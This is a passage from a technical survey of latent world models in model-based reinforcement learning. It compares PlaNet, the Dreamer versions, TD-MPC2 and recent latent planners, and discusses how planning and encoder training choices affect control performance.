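Hafner and colleagues compared three transition models in PlaNet on six simulated control tasks: the RSSM, a purely deterministic GRU and a purely random state-space model. They trained each version five times and tested each run on ten episodes. The RSSM performed best, and both its deterministic and random parts mattered on all the tasks. The random part mattered more, since the agent did not learn with the deterministic model.

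This is surprising at first, because the simulators are deterministic. Hafner and colleagues suggest two explanations. The agent cannot fully determine the starting state from the images, so the tasks look random to it. The noise may also give the planner a safety margin, since an action sequence has to score well on a path that varies. The second explanation fits the Take Cover experiment, where a controller trained at a low temperature learned nothing useful for the real game.

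The comparison may exaggerate the RSSM's lead. PlaNet's networks use the ReLU activation function by default. Hafner and colleagues found that ELU, a smooth alternative, improved both the purely random and the purely deterministic model but made little difference to the RSSM. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to the choice of activation function. The RSSM's robustness to such choices is still a practical advantage.

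### Recovering positions and velocities

Each of PlaNet's observations is a single frame, which contains no velocity. To test whether the latent state contains it anyway, Hafner and colleagues froze a trained model and taught small networks to predict the simulator's true positions, velocities and rewards from the latent state. They then compared these predictions with the true values during open-loop prediction, where the model receives the actions but no further images. The latent state contained most of the information about the true state, and the model predicted the true state accurately beyond the planner's 12-step horizon.

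The recurrent state therefore serves the same purpose as the stacked images in E2C. LeWM, the 2026 model without memory, failed the corresponding test for velocity.

From five frames of a simulated running cheetah, the model also predicted and decoded images that closely matched the real ones for the next 50 steps. The action sequences in this test came from episodes the agent had collected itself, with some random noise on the actions, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences that a planner also scores.

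### Randomness that comes from the inference

PlaNet's encoder infers each state only from the images up to that point. This is called filtering, whereas smoothing also uses later images. Hafner and colleagues chose filtering because an agent has no future images when it acts. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this choice distorts the dynamics the model learns.

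They illustrate the problem with a stranger who tells you that a box contains a hamster. You believe it, and then a cat jumps out. You should conclude that the stranger was wrong, but if you cannot revise your earlier belief, you have to conclude that hamsters can turn into cats. Similarly, a filtering model has to attribute every surprise to the transition, so it learns transitions that are more random than the real ones. This is a case of the conditioning gap that Bayer and colleagues described, with future images as the missing input.

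Becker and Neumann demonstrated the effect on a small linear system with four state variables and known noise. They generated 1,000 sequences of 50 steps and trained one model with smoothing inference and one with filtering inference. The smoothing model recovered the true transition noise, while the filtering model greatly overestimated it. The filtering model's transition matrix was also about ten times farther from the true one than the smoothing model's.

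Becker and Neumann then gave the RSSM smoothing inference by adding a GRU that runs backwards over the images during training. Control got worse for both PlaNet's planner and Dreamer's learned policy. In their interpretation, the exaggerated randomness had kept the transition model from being overconfident in states that the data cover poorly, so removing it exposed the agent to the model's errors. But the backward GRU is also an extra network to train, and they consider it a poor design, so the test does not show whether control got worse because of the lost randomness or the added network.

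Their own model, the VRKN, is a better test. It has no deterministic path. Its latent dynamics are locally linear, so Kalman formulas can compute the smoothed states without an additional network. It represents uncertainty about the transition model itself with dropout, which randomly switches off units. On the standard tasks, it matched the RSSM with both planner and policy. Without dropout it did not, particularly with the policy. This supports the idea that the agent needs some source of caution. It also shows that a purely random state can remember well enough if the rest of the model suits it.

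VRKN-based agents scored higher than RSSM-based agents in three settings with real uncertainty. Becker and Neumann covered parts of the images with moving discs or walls, showed the agent only every fourth to eighth image, or combined these infrequent images with frequent readings from the robot's own sensors. When images were missing, the gap was larger if they also added noise to the actions, as the argument about filtering predicts. With occlusions, the VRKN's reconstructions were much better than the RSSM's, but the gain in reward was small.

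### Discrete latents and a split KL term

DreamerV2 (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*) kept the RSSM's equations but changed the random part of the state and its loss. It replaced the 30 Gaussian entries with 32 categorical variables, each of which takes one of 32 values. A sample is then a vector of 1,024 numbers, of which 32 are ones and the rest are zeros. Sampling a category has no gradient, so the program uses the sample in the forward pass and the gradient of the probabilities in the backward pass, a technique called the straight-through estimator.

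Hafner and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the improvement and say they do not know which is right. One is that a categorical variable can represent events that either happen or don't, which a single Gaussian describes badly. Others are that the sparse vector may generalise better and that its gradients may be less likely to explode or vanish.

The second change, KL balancing, separates the two effects of the KL term:

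$$
\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.8
$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution, $p$ is the prediction, and sg marks the distribution held fixed when computing the gradient. The first term trains the prediction, and the second pulls the encoder towards it. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the first term has four times the weight of the second. This matters most early in training, when the predictions are poor and moving the encoder towards them would lose information. KL balancing replaced the free nats.

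Hafner and colleagues removed each change separately and trained the reduced agents on 55 Atari games. The table gives the median score, where 1 is the level of a professional human player, and the average share of the human world record, capped at 1 for each game. The last column counts the games on which the full agent did better than the reduced agent, did worse or came within 5%.

| Version | Median score | Share of record | Full agent better / worse / tied |
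|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamerV2 | 1.64 | 0.25 | – |
| Gaussian latents | 1.08 | 0.19 | 42 / 8 / 5 |
| No KL balancing | 0.84 | 0.16 | 44 / 6 / 5 |

Each version was trained only twice per game, so the results for single games are noisy, but differences on more than 40 of 55 games are unlikely to be due to chance. Changing the loss mattered at least as much as changing the latent variables. A larger number of binary variables did worse than the categorical ones, so making the latent variables discrete was not enough on its own.

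DreamerV2 still needed a different overall weight on the KL term for different kinds of task, 0.1 for Atari and 1 for continuous control. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) removed this need in DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. They increased the difference between the weights on the term's two parts, using 1 for training the prediction and 0.1 for restraining the encoder, and brought back the free allowance, now 1 nat for each part. The same setting then worked for both simple games and detailed 3D scenes.

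They also mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable. No value can have a probability below about 0.0003, which limits the divergence to about 8 nats per variable and prevents the loss spikes seen in earlier experiments. When they removed the new techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, the KL objective mattered most. Performance also rose steadily as they enlarged the model from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and the larger models needed less experience.

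All three versions sample the entries of $z_t$ independently given $h_t$, so the sampled values can be inconsistent with each other, as in World Models. The loss term that constrains the encoder reduces this problem by favouring encodings that a prediction with independent entries can match.

### Transformers in place of the recurrent network

The GRU has to compress the whole past into a few hundred numbers, and it has to process a sequence one step at a time. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *TransDreamer*, replaced it with a transformer, a network that can look up any earlier step directly:

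$$h_t = \mathrm{transformer}(z_{1:t-1}, a_{1:t-1})$$

The transformer needs every $z_t$ in advance to process all the time steps in parallel during training. Chen and colleagues therefore removed $h_t$ from the encoder, which now receives only the current image, as in World Models. When they made only this change in an ordinary Dreamer agent, performance stayed about the same. The memory can evidently be left out of the encoder as long as the decoder and the policy still receive it.

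The benefit appeared in tasks that need a long memory. In one, an agent has to collect coloured balls in a hidden order that changes with each episode. A mistake resets the balls, so the agent has to remember what it has already tried. With four balls on a small grid, the transformer agent completed the order at least once in 23% of episodes and DreamerV2 in 7%. Chen and colleagues also compared the models' predictions in a 3D version, after the models had seen 70 real frames. The transformer correctly predicted 53% of the rewards for collecting a ball, compared with 35% for the RSSM. With the balls farther apart, the gap narrowed to 37% against 33%.

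On a few control tasks and Atari games that need only a short memory, the two agents reached similar scores, but the transformer agent usually learned more slowly. It also needed more computer memory, so Chen and colleagues could start simulated rollouts from only some of the recorded states. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) makes the same replacement in DreamerV3.

Dreamer 4 replaces the RSSM with a transformer. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) argue that the earlier architecture is accurate in narrow environments but cannot fit complex, realistic ones. The transformer receives the earlier latent states and the actions, and predicts the next latent state by refining random noise in four passes. The latent states are continuous again and come from an encoder that Hafner and colleagues train first and then freeze.

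This model keeps the RSSM's memory and randomness in a different form. Its memory comes from the transformer's access to earlier steps, and its randomness comes from the noise that each prediction starts from. Because the network refines all the entries together, they can be consistent about whether an event happened, which independent draws cannot ensure. The model also adds a little noise to the earlier latent states when it predicts, which makes it less sensitive to small errors in its own output.

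In Minecraft, Dreamer 4 became the first agent to obtain diamonds after training only on recorded play. DreamerV3, which uses an RSSM, had already obtained them, but it trained by playing the game. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Dreamer 4's result to its more expressive model and 2,500 hours of varied human play, and notes that the new model is slower to sample from. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the progress came from replacing the RSSM.

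## Choosing actions: latent planning or a learned policy

The first Dreamer agent kept PlaNet's transition model but replaced its planner with a policy, a network that maps the latent state directly to an action. PlaNet searches for a new action at every step, while Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts inside the model. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, which picks the agent's next action, from background planning, which improves the agent while it is not acting. In these terms, PlaNet plans at decision time and Dreamer plans in the background.

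### The cross-entropy method in PlaNet

PlaNet's planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), keeps a Gaussian distribution over plans of 12 actions. Each entry of each action has its own mean and spread, which start at 0 and 1. The planner repeats four steps ten times:

1. Draw 1,000 action sequences from the distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the transition model from the current latent state and add up the predicted rewards.
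3. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals.
4. Set the mean and spread of every entry to those of the 100 sequences.

PlaNet's agent executes the mean of the first action and discards the other eleven. It repeats each action for two to eight simulator steps, depending on the task, so a plan covers 24 to 96 steps.

For an example of the search small enough to do by hand, suppose the latent state is a position, currently 2, and each action adds its value to it. The reward after each step is minus the distance from 0. The planner looks two steps ahead, draws five action sequences per round and keeps the best two.

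| Round | Actions | Predicted positions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, −0.4 | 2.4, 2.0 | −4.4 |
| 1 | −1.2, 0.3 | 0.8, 1.1 | −1.9 |
| 1 | −0.3, −1.0 | 1.7, 0.7 | −2.4 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.6 | 2.9, 3.5 | −6.4 |
| 1 | −0.1, 0.8 | 1.9, 2.7 | −4.6 |
| 2 | −1.4, −0.5 | 0.6, 0.1 | −0.7 |
| 2 | −0.6, −1.1 | 1.4, 0.3 | −1.7 |
| 2 | −0.9, 0.2 | 1.1, 1.3 | −2.4 |
| 2 | −0.3, −0.2 | 1.7, 1.5 | −3.2 |
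| 2 | −1.1, −0.9 | 0.9, 0.0 | −0.9 |

The best two sequences of the first round have a mean of (−0.75, −0.35). Their average distance from that mean is 0.45 for the first action and 0.65 for the second. The second round samples from a narrower distribution with this mean and spread. The best two sequences of that round have a mean of (−1.25, −0.7), so the agent executes −1.25 and moves to 0.75. The ideal first action is −2, but the spread of the first action is now only 0.15, so further rounds would hardly get closer. PlaNet samples many more sequences per round, which makes it less likely that the search narrows too early.

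The example uses 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 latent transitions. PlaNet uses 1,000 × 12 × 10 = 120,000 for each decision. An episode of 1,000 simulator steps has 250 decisions when each action is repeated four times, so planning for the whole episode takes 30 million transitions.

The reward network takes the latent state as input, so none of these transitions needs to produce an image. Decoding every predicted state would mean generating almost 1.5 billion pixel values per decision. Hafner and colleagues also found that one random path per action sequence was enough, so they used the computation to evaluate more sequences.

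### What CEM and iLQR need from the model

iLQR needs a smooth, nearly linear transition model and a quadratic cost. If the model meets these demands, the planner is very economical. One pass over E2C's ten-step plan evaluates the transition network ten times and solves a few small matrix equations.

CEM needs only a model that runs quickly and a score for each plan, so the dynamics can be random or change abruptly when a foot hits the ground, and the reward can have any shape. In PlaNet's cup task, for example, the reward is zero until the ball is in the cup, which leaves iLQR no slope to follow. CEM can still find the reward if some of the sampled action sequences reach it. A sample of 1,000 almost certainly includes such a sequence if one random sequence in a hundred reaches the reward, but misses it 37% of the time if only one in a thousand does.

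The search also gets harder as plans get longer. The simulated cheetah has six action values per step, so a 12-step plan has 72 numbers, and CEM treats them all as independent. If half of the best plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean goes straight into it. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but the distribution can't represent both routes.

Hafner and colleagues chose CEM because it was robust and solved all their tasks when it had the true dynamics. They note that E2C and RCE had been hard to scale beyond simple tasks such as balancing a cart-pole.

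### How much the search matters

Hafner and colleagues tested whether refining plans helps by replacing CEM with a planner that samples 1,000 action sequences once and picks the best. CEM did better on all six tasks, but it also scores ten times as many sequences, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of refinement from the effect of more search.

Planning also affects which data the model learns from. An agent that collected its episodes with random actions did worse than PlaNet on all six tasks. Hafner and colleagues found that collecting data by planning was necessary on the cart-pole, finger and walker tasks.

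The PlaNet paper also tested planner settings on the cheetah task, using the true simulator instead of a learned model. Scores ranged from 132 to 837. A horizon of about eight steps was best. Six was too short, and much longer horizons lowered scores because there were more possible plans to search. Trying more sequences, running more rounds, and keeping fewer of the best sequences tended to help.

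With PlaNet's own settings and the true simulator, CEM scored 656 on the cheetah, about the same as the 662 that PlaNet reached with its learned model. On this task, the planner limited PlaNet's score more than the model did. The result that more search helps applies only to an exact simulator, which has no errors for the planner to exploit. With a learned model, more rounds of search can make the plans worse, as Tian and colleagues found.

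### Rewards beyond the horizon: Dreamer

PlaNet's planner doesn't count rewards beyond its planning horizon. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.1 per step where it stands, and a place 15 steps away gives 1 per step. A 12-step planner predicts a total of 1.2 for staying and 0 for walking there, so the agent stays. Replanning doesn't help because each new plan has the same horizon.

A value function, which estimates the future reward from a given state, fixes this. With a discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes each reward worth 1% less for every step of delay, staying forever is worth 10 and walking to the better place is worth $0.99^{15} \times 100 \approx 86$.

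Dreamer, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dream to Control*, trains such a value network together with its policy. It first trains an RSSM on recorded sequences, as PlaNet does, and then holds the model fixed while it improves the policy. Each update starts from all 2,500 latent states in a batch of 50 sequences of 50 steps. From each state, the policy and the transition model produce a 15-step rollout, and the reward and value networks score every state along it. The return over $k$ steps is

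$$V^k(z_\tau) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=\tau}^{\tau+k-1} \gamma^{\,n-\tau} r_n + \gamma^k\, v(z_{\tau+k})\Big]$$

where $z_\tau$ is the whole latent state, including the memory, $r_n$ is a predicted reward and $v$ is the value network. Small $k$ relies mostly on the value network, which may be wrong, and large $k$ relies on a long rollout, which may drift. Dreamer averages over the choices, with $\lambda = 0.95$ and $H$ as the number of steps left in the rollout:

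$$V^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{H-1} \lambda^{k-1} V^k + \lambda^{H-1} V^H$$

For a three-step rollout with rewards 0, 0 and 1 and value estimates 5, 6 and 8, the three returns are 4.95, 5.88 and 8.74, and their weighted average is 8.42. The longest return has a weight of 90% here, but 49% in a 15-step rollout. Training fits the value network to these averages and adjusts the policy to increase them.

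Because every part of the rollout is a neural network, Dreamer can compute how a change in the policy's weights would change the return. In a simple example, the policy is $a = wz$ with $w = 0$, the transition is $z' = z + a$ and the reward is $-(z')^2$. Starting from $z = 2$, the reward is $-4$ and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $-8$. A gradient step of size 0.05 sets $w$ to $-0.4$, which moves the next state to 1.2 and raises the reward to $-1.44$. One rollout is enough to find the direction in which to change $w$, whereas the evolutionary search in World Models had to compare many controllers.

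Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with PlaNet's planner and with a policy trained without a value network, over a range of horizons. Dreamer was much less sensitive to the horizon, and at 20 steps it beat both alternatives on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four. The two alternatives were short-sighted. They did well only on tasks that reward quick reactions, such as walking, and failed on tasks that require planning further ahead, such as swinging up a two-link acrobot. Since the policy without a value network had this weakness, Dreamer's advantage on the longer-term tasks comes largely from its value network.

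Dreamer took about 3 hours to train per million simulator steps, compared with 11 hours for PlaNet. It computes 3.75 million latent transitions in the 100 updates between episodes, and then needs only one pass through the policy per action. PlaNet's search would use about 60 million transitions over the same episode, with each action repeated twice.

### A short search with a learned value: TD-MPC2

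Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, kept the planner and added a value estimate at the end of the plan. Their planner looks for the action sequence that maximises

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

where $R$ predicts the reward and $Q$ predicts the total later reward after taking action $a_H$ in state $z_H$. With the value estimate, a plan of only three steps can be enough. In the example above, walking would win as long as $Q$ had learned that the better place lies ahead.

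The search resembles CEM. Each round scores 512 sequences, keeps the best 64 and computes a weighted average of them. A policy network proposes 24 of the 512 sequences, and the search starts from the previous plan, shifted by one step. Six rounds take 9,216 latent transitions, about a thirteenth of PlaNet's count. The search runs eight rounds for tasks with 20 or more action dimensions.

TD-MPC2 has no decoder. It trains the encoder, the transition model, $R$ and $Q$ together to predict the next latent state, the reward and the value. The target for $Q$ is the recorded reward plus a discounted estimate of the next state's value under the policy's action, computed with a slowly changing copy of $Q$. The policy learns to choose actions with high $Q$ values, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

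The value estimate also adds a new kind of error, because the planner will favour final states that $Q$ overrates. TD-MPC2 trains five versions of $Q$ and computes each training target from the lower estimate of two chosen at random. For an agent trained on recorded data from 80 tasks, Hansen and colleagues also tested a penalty on plans where the five versions disagree. A moderate penalty raised the average score from 56.5 to 62.0, but a penalty ten times stronger lowered it to 44.1.

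### How much search a latent planner needs

Many recent models plan towards a goal image with a fixed budget of 9,000 action sequences per decision, close to PlaNet's 10,000. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far they could cut this budget for 16 combinations of model and task. They tried budgets from small to large, running each on the same practice episodes as the full search. They accepted the first budget that was at least 95% likely to lower the success rate by no more than two percentage points, then tested it on 100 new episodes.

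The accepted budgets averaged 30% of the full one, and in 14 of the 16 cases the success rate on the new episodes was at most two points lower. The table gives the results for LeWM and for INTACT, a model that also learns to propose actions and starts its search from the proposal.

| Model and task | Sequences per decision | Success, reduced search | Success, full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, PushT | 4,500 | 88% | 85% |
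| LeWM, Cube | 1,200 | 74% | 71% |
| LeWM, Reacher | 7,200 | 82% | 82% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 2,700 | 91% | 91% |
| INTACT, PushT | 2,400 | 94% | 95% |
| INTACT, Cube | 300 | 100% | 98% |
| INTACT, Reacher | 300 | 100% | 85% |
| INTACT, TwoRoom | 300 | 100% | 100% |

With 100 episodes, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The gap for INTACT on Reacher is too large for that, so 29 more rounds of search made good proposals worse, probably because the planner was exploiting errors in the predicted cost.

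Cutting the search budget reduces planning time by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of sequences. For PRISM, another of the models, a fifteenfold smaller search on Cube cut planning time per episode from 34 to 11 seconds. Li and colleagues also found that the planners re-encoded the current and goal images in every round. Encoding them only once made planning up to 2.45 times faster and did not change any tested outcome.

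A learned planner can reduce the number of rollouts much further. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduced RP1, which runs its current plan through the model and passes the predicted value and its gradient to a network that revises the plan. RP1 matched or beat the strongest existing planners in three domains with nine rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the best competitor.

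Pham and Bera (2026) also returned to gradients in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*. Their planner, LEAP, starts from the output of a network trained on expert actions and adjusts the whole plan by differentiating through a frozen LeWM. Like iLQR, it uses derivatives of the dynamics, but it doesn't need a quadratic cost. It averaged 94.8% success over four tasks, compared with 77.5% for CEM. On Cube, it refined only one candidate plan.

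Pham and Bera's comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gradients, because LEAP had two other advantages over CEM. It had an expert-trained starting point, and it used a second cost that compares the predicted final state with the goal in terms of quantities such as positions, which come from a decoder trained on simulator states. One of their PushT examples shows why a second cost can help. CEM found a plan with a lower latent cost than the expert's actions, 4.40 against 4.75, but the plan's largest action was 2.3 times the expert's.

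### Distance along the latent manifold

Planning with a latent cost can fail even when every prediction is correct. Suppose an encoder maps the positions along a corridor to three quarters of a circle with a radius of 1, with the goal at one end. The far end of the corridor is 1.41 from the goal in a straight line. As an agent moves from there towards the goal, this distance rises to 2 before it falls, so a planner with a short horizon stays where it is.

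*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in LeWM. In TwoRoom, where only a moving dot changes in the image, the latent distance ranked positions correctly only within about 12 pixels of the goal. Its rank correlation with the true path length was −0.17 over the whole map, and in every failed episode the agent got stuck far from the goal. The latent states still contained the dot's position, and methods that rely only on nearby points could recover the layout of the rooms.

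To fix this, they encode a sample of training images, link each latent state to its nearest neighbours in a graph, and compute the shortest path between every pair of states. The planner then scores a predicted state by the length of its shortest path to the goal, or by the straight-line distance if the two are close. The encoder and transition model stay unchanged, and a CEM search takes at most 7% longer.

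You et al. compared the two costs on 300 start-goal pairs for each task and distance. The table gives the success rates for the most distant goals. The last two columns give results on 100 of those pairs, with the true simulator in place of the learned transition model.

| Task | Straight line | Graph | Straight line, exact predictions | Graph, exact predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27.3% | 94.6% | 19% | 100% |
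| Reacher | 80.6% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Cube | 34.8% | 50.6% | 38% | 74% |
| PushT | 12.8% | 27.9% | 13% | 36% |

Exact predictions barely improved planning with the straight-line cost, so better dynamics would not have fixed these failures. Quadrupling the number of CEM candidates added at most 3.2 points. The graph helps less in Cube and PushT, where contact matters. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but cannot lift it. All the start and goal pairs came from episodes in the model's training data, so it is unclear how well the graph works for unfamiliar goals.

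### Random outcomes that the agent cannot undo

The links in this graph run both ways, so it can't represent a step that the agent can take but not reverse. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can reach its goal in 10 steps across thin ice or in 20 steps around it. Half the time, the ice breaks and the agent is stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing takes $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30$ steps on average, so the detour is better.

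LeWM's planner crosses the ice anyway because the model predicts a single future, an average of crossing and falling in. An agent stuck in the ice near the goal also scores better on latent distance than one safely on the detour.

Chowdhury and colleagues kept LeWM frozen and built a planner, CoLaP, that changes planning in three ways. A small network turns each prediction into eight sampled futures. A learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal replaces the latent distance, and the estimate for a route can differ from the estimate for its reverse. Plans can also branch on what the agent will observe, so a detour to check which of two doors is locked can be worthwhile.

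The estimate learns which steps are irreversible, and it needs no failure labels. Training pushes up the estimated time between random pairs of images but keeps it at one step or less between consecutive ones. Falling into the ice takes one step, so that estimate stays low. No recorded episode shows a climb back out, so training can push up the estimate for the return. A symmetric estimate would give the same short time in both directions.

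In tests of CoLaP's parts on four navigation and reaching tasks with random hazards, the basic planner succeeded 55.4% of the time on average. Adding sampled futures alone raised this to 61.9%, adding the time estimate alone raised it to 67.9%, and adding both raised it to 88.9%. Sampled futures reveal the risk, but the planner avoids it reliably only if its score penalizes failure heavily. Branching added only another 2.5 points, because falls on these tasks come without warning, so the planner has nothing useful to observe beforehand. A planner with one predicted future was also given 20 to 22 times more candidates, enough to match CoLaP's planning time, but this helped on only one of the four tasks, by 10 points.

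### When planning beats a learned policy

Planning works better than a learned policy when the model is accurate over the length of the plan, the score reflects real progress and the agent has time to search. A planner can also pursue a new goal without further training, whereas Dreamer's policy has to train for each new reward. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a policy is optimised during training and then acts without solving a planning problem at every step.

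Chowdhury and colleagues compare planning with learned policies unusually directly, because they trained three policies on the same frozen LeWM encodings that their planners used. One policy imitates the recorded actions, and the other two also learn values. The table gives the success rates of LeWM's own planner, CoLaP and the best of the three policies on each task.

| Task | LeWM planner | CoLaP | Best policy |
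|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, thin ice | 75.0% | 99.5% | 67.0% |
| Two rooms, one door with a cracked floor | 39.0% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Two rooms, random pushes | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Two rooms, locked door | 0% | 71.0% | 7.0% |
| Reaching, thin hazard | 60.5% | 92.0% | 78.0% |
| Reaching, wide hazard | 57.0% | 90.5% | 79.5% |
| PushT, pit for the block | 37.5% | 13.5% | 42.0% |
| PushT, pit for the pusher | 46.0% | 50.5% | 65.5% |
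| Cube, hole in the table | 0% | 0.5% | 32.5% |

The ordinary LeWM planner did worse than the best of three policies on eight of the nine tasks. Picking the best policy separately for each task favors the policies, but even the best single policy averaged 56.9%, compared with 45.4% for the planner. CoLaP averaged 66.8%. It beat or tied the policies on all the navigation and reaching tasks and did worse on the three tasks that involve pushing or carrying an object.

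A better search wouldn't fix the causes of two of those three losses. In the Cube task, the robot arm fills most of the image, and LeWM's encoding hardly changes when the cube moves. The planner therefore matches the arm's pose in the goal image and drops the cube. A policy trained on recorded actions can copy what worked in the data, even if the latent distance doesn't reflect it. In the PushT task with a pit for the block, the planner doesn't look far enough ahead to find the safe route, which is longer than the plan and begins by moving away from the goal. The same kind of short-sightedness held back PlaNet.

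Combining the two approaches avoids some of these weaknesses, but the evidence that planning itself helps is less direct. TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned policy and value function, matched DreamerV3's policy on ten image-based tasks and beat it on harder control tasks without images. The two agents also train their models differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that lead came from planning.

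## Training the encoder and the dynamics separately or jointly

A planner and a policy both depend on what the encoder puts into the latent state, which depends on how the encoder was trained. Some of these systems use "two-stage" training, which can mean either that the encoder trains first and the dynamics model then trains on its fixed outputs, or that the whole model trains first, on data collected once, and the controller comes afterwards. A system can do either without the other. For example, LeWM trains its encoder and dynamics together, but on a fixed set of recordings.

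### Which losses reach the encoder

A loss trains the encoder only if its gradient reaches the encoder's weights. In World Models, the LSTM trains on codes that the VAE has already produced, so its prediction errors update only the LSTM. In E2C, the latent KL term trains the encoder through both the encoding of the current image, from which the prediction starts, and the encoding of the next image, which the prediction has to match. PlaNet's KL term does the same, and its reward prediction loss also trains the encoder.

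| System | Losses that change the encoder | Data for the model |
|---|---|---|
| E2C | Reconstruction of both images, KL to the fixed prior, latent KL | Collected once, from randomly sampled states |
| RCE | All four terms of its bound | Collected once |
| SOLAR | Reconstruction, fit of the linear dynamics and the quadratic cost | Random episodes for the encoder, then fresh episodes for the local dynamics |
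| World Models | Reconstruction, KL to the fixed prior | Collected once, in 10,000 random episodes |
| PlaNet | Reconstruction, reward prediction, KL to the transition model's prediction | Five random episodes, then new ones throughout training |

SOLAR is a mixed case, because it trains its encoder jointly with a dynamics model and then keeps the encoder effectively fixed while the agent refits the local dynamics. World Models trains its VAE before its LSTM, and it used no frames from its Car Racing controller's 1.84 million episodes to update either one. PlaNet trains its encoder and dynamics jointly and keeps updating both as the agent collects data, as did the pendulum agent that Wahlström, Schön and Deisenroth built in 2015.

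### What separate training costs a planner

Suppose a dot moves one place to the right at every step, through four positions, and the encoder gives each image a single number. An autoencoder with a flexible decoder can reconstruct the images equally well from the codes 0, 1, 2, 3 or 0, 2, 1, 3, since each image has its own code either way. The first sequence is much easier to predict because every step adds 1. In the second, the steps are +2, −1 and +2, and the best constant step has a mean squared error of 2. Joint training includes this prediction error in the encoder's loss, while separate training leaves it out.

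The second arrangement also misleads a planner that measures distance to the goal by comparing codes. If the goal is the fourth position, with code 3, then the third position is 2 away and the second is only 1 away, so moving the dot from the second position to the third seems to take it farther from the goal.

Watter and colleagues tested this by comparing E2C with three separately trained baselines with the same architecture: a plain autoencoder, a VAE, and a VAE with a slowness term, which favours codes that change little from one frame to the next. The first two received the training images without actions or information about their order. A dynamics network then learned to predict their codes. The table gives the losses for reconstructing the current image and predicting the next one (lower is better), and the success rate.

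| Model | Plane: current image | Plane: next image | Plane: success | Pendulum: current image | Pendulum: next image | Pendulum: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, separate | 11.5 | 3,539 | 0% | 8.9 | 13,434 | 0% |
| VAE, separate | 3.6 | 652 | 0% | 7.5 | 8,791 | 0% |
| VAE with slowness, separate | 10.5 | 104 | 0% | 26.5 | 780 | 0% |
| Non-linear E2C, joint | 8.3 | 11.3 | 96.6% | 59.6 | 72.6 | 63.3% |
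| E2C, joint | 7.7 | 9.7 | 100% | 84.0 | 89.3 | 90% |

On the pendulum, the separately trained VAE reconstructed the current image about eleven times better than E2C and predicted the next one almost a hundred times worse. Joint training lost some detail in each image but produced a latent space that the transition model could predict.

Information about time was not enough for control. The slowness term cut the VAE's next-image loss sixfold on the plane and elevenfold on the pendulum, but the agent never succeeded, and the cost of its trajectories on the plane hardly changed (89.1 against 91.3). The term pulls the encodings of neighbouring frames together regardless of the action that connects them, whereas planning requires predicting what each action does.

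The comparison with non-linear E2C is the fairest of these, because it also predicts the next latent state with an ordinary network. It differs from the VAE baseline mainly in its joint training, and it succeeded 96.6% and 63.3% of the time. So the local linearity of E2C explains only a small part of the gap. The baselines also don't seem to have failed because their latent states had only two or three dimensions, since Watter and colleagues reported that larger ones did not improve control for any method they tried. PILCO's failure on autoencoder features in experiments by Wahlström and colleagues also suggests that separate training is the problem.

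However, the baselines learned from very little data, at most 15,000 transitions. With many more, a large enough dynamics network might learn the dynamics even in a badly arranged latent space, although distances in that space would still be misleading.

### Why World Models trained its parts apart

Ha and Schmidhuber could in principle have trained the VAE and the recurrent network together, but they found that training them separately was more practical and gave satisfactory results. Each network trained in less than an hour on a single GPU, and neither needed an exhaustive hyperparameter search.

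Because the codes are fixed, the LSTM can train on whole episodes at once and has stable targets. If the encoder were still training, the correct prediction for a given frame would keep changing. The LSTM also cannot alter the codes, so it cannot make its task easier by having the encoder discard information.

The weaknesses that made E2C's separately trained baselines fail mattered less in World Models. In Car Racing, the controller learned from the game's score, so the distance between latent codes played no role, and it never relied on long predictions. In Take Cover, the controller did train on long simulated episodes, but its objective was survival time, so it still needed no latent distance. The LSTM had also learned from roughly two million recorded steps instead of a few thousand, and its mixture of Gaussians could represent jumps between distant codes that a simpler transition model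 would have blurred.

### Detail that the task does not need

Ha and Schmidhuber identified the main drawback of training their VAE separately, which is that it can encode details irrelevant to the task and miss relevant ones. In Doom, the VAE reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which has no effect on survival. In Car Racing, it failed to reproduce the road tiles that the agent earns points by driving over.

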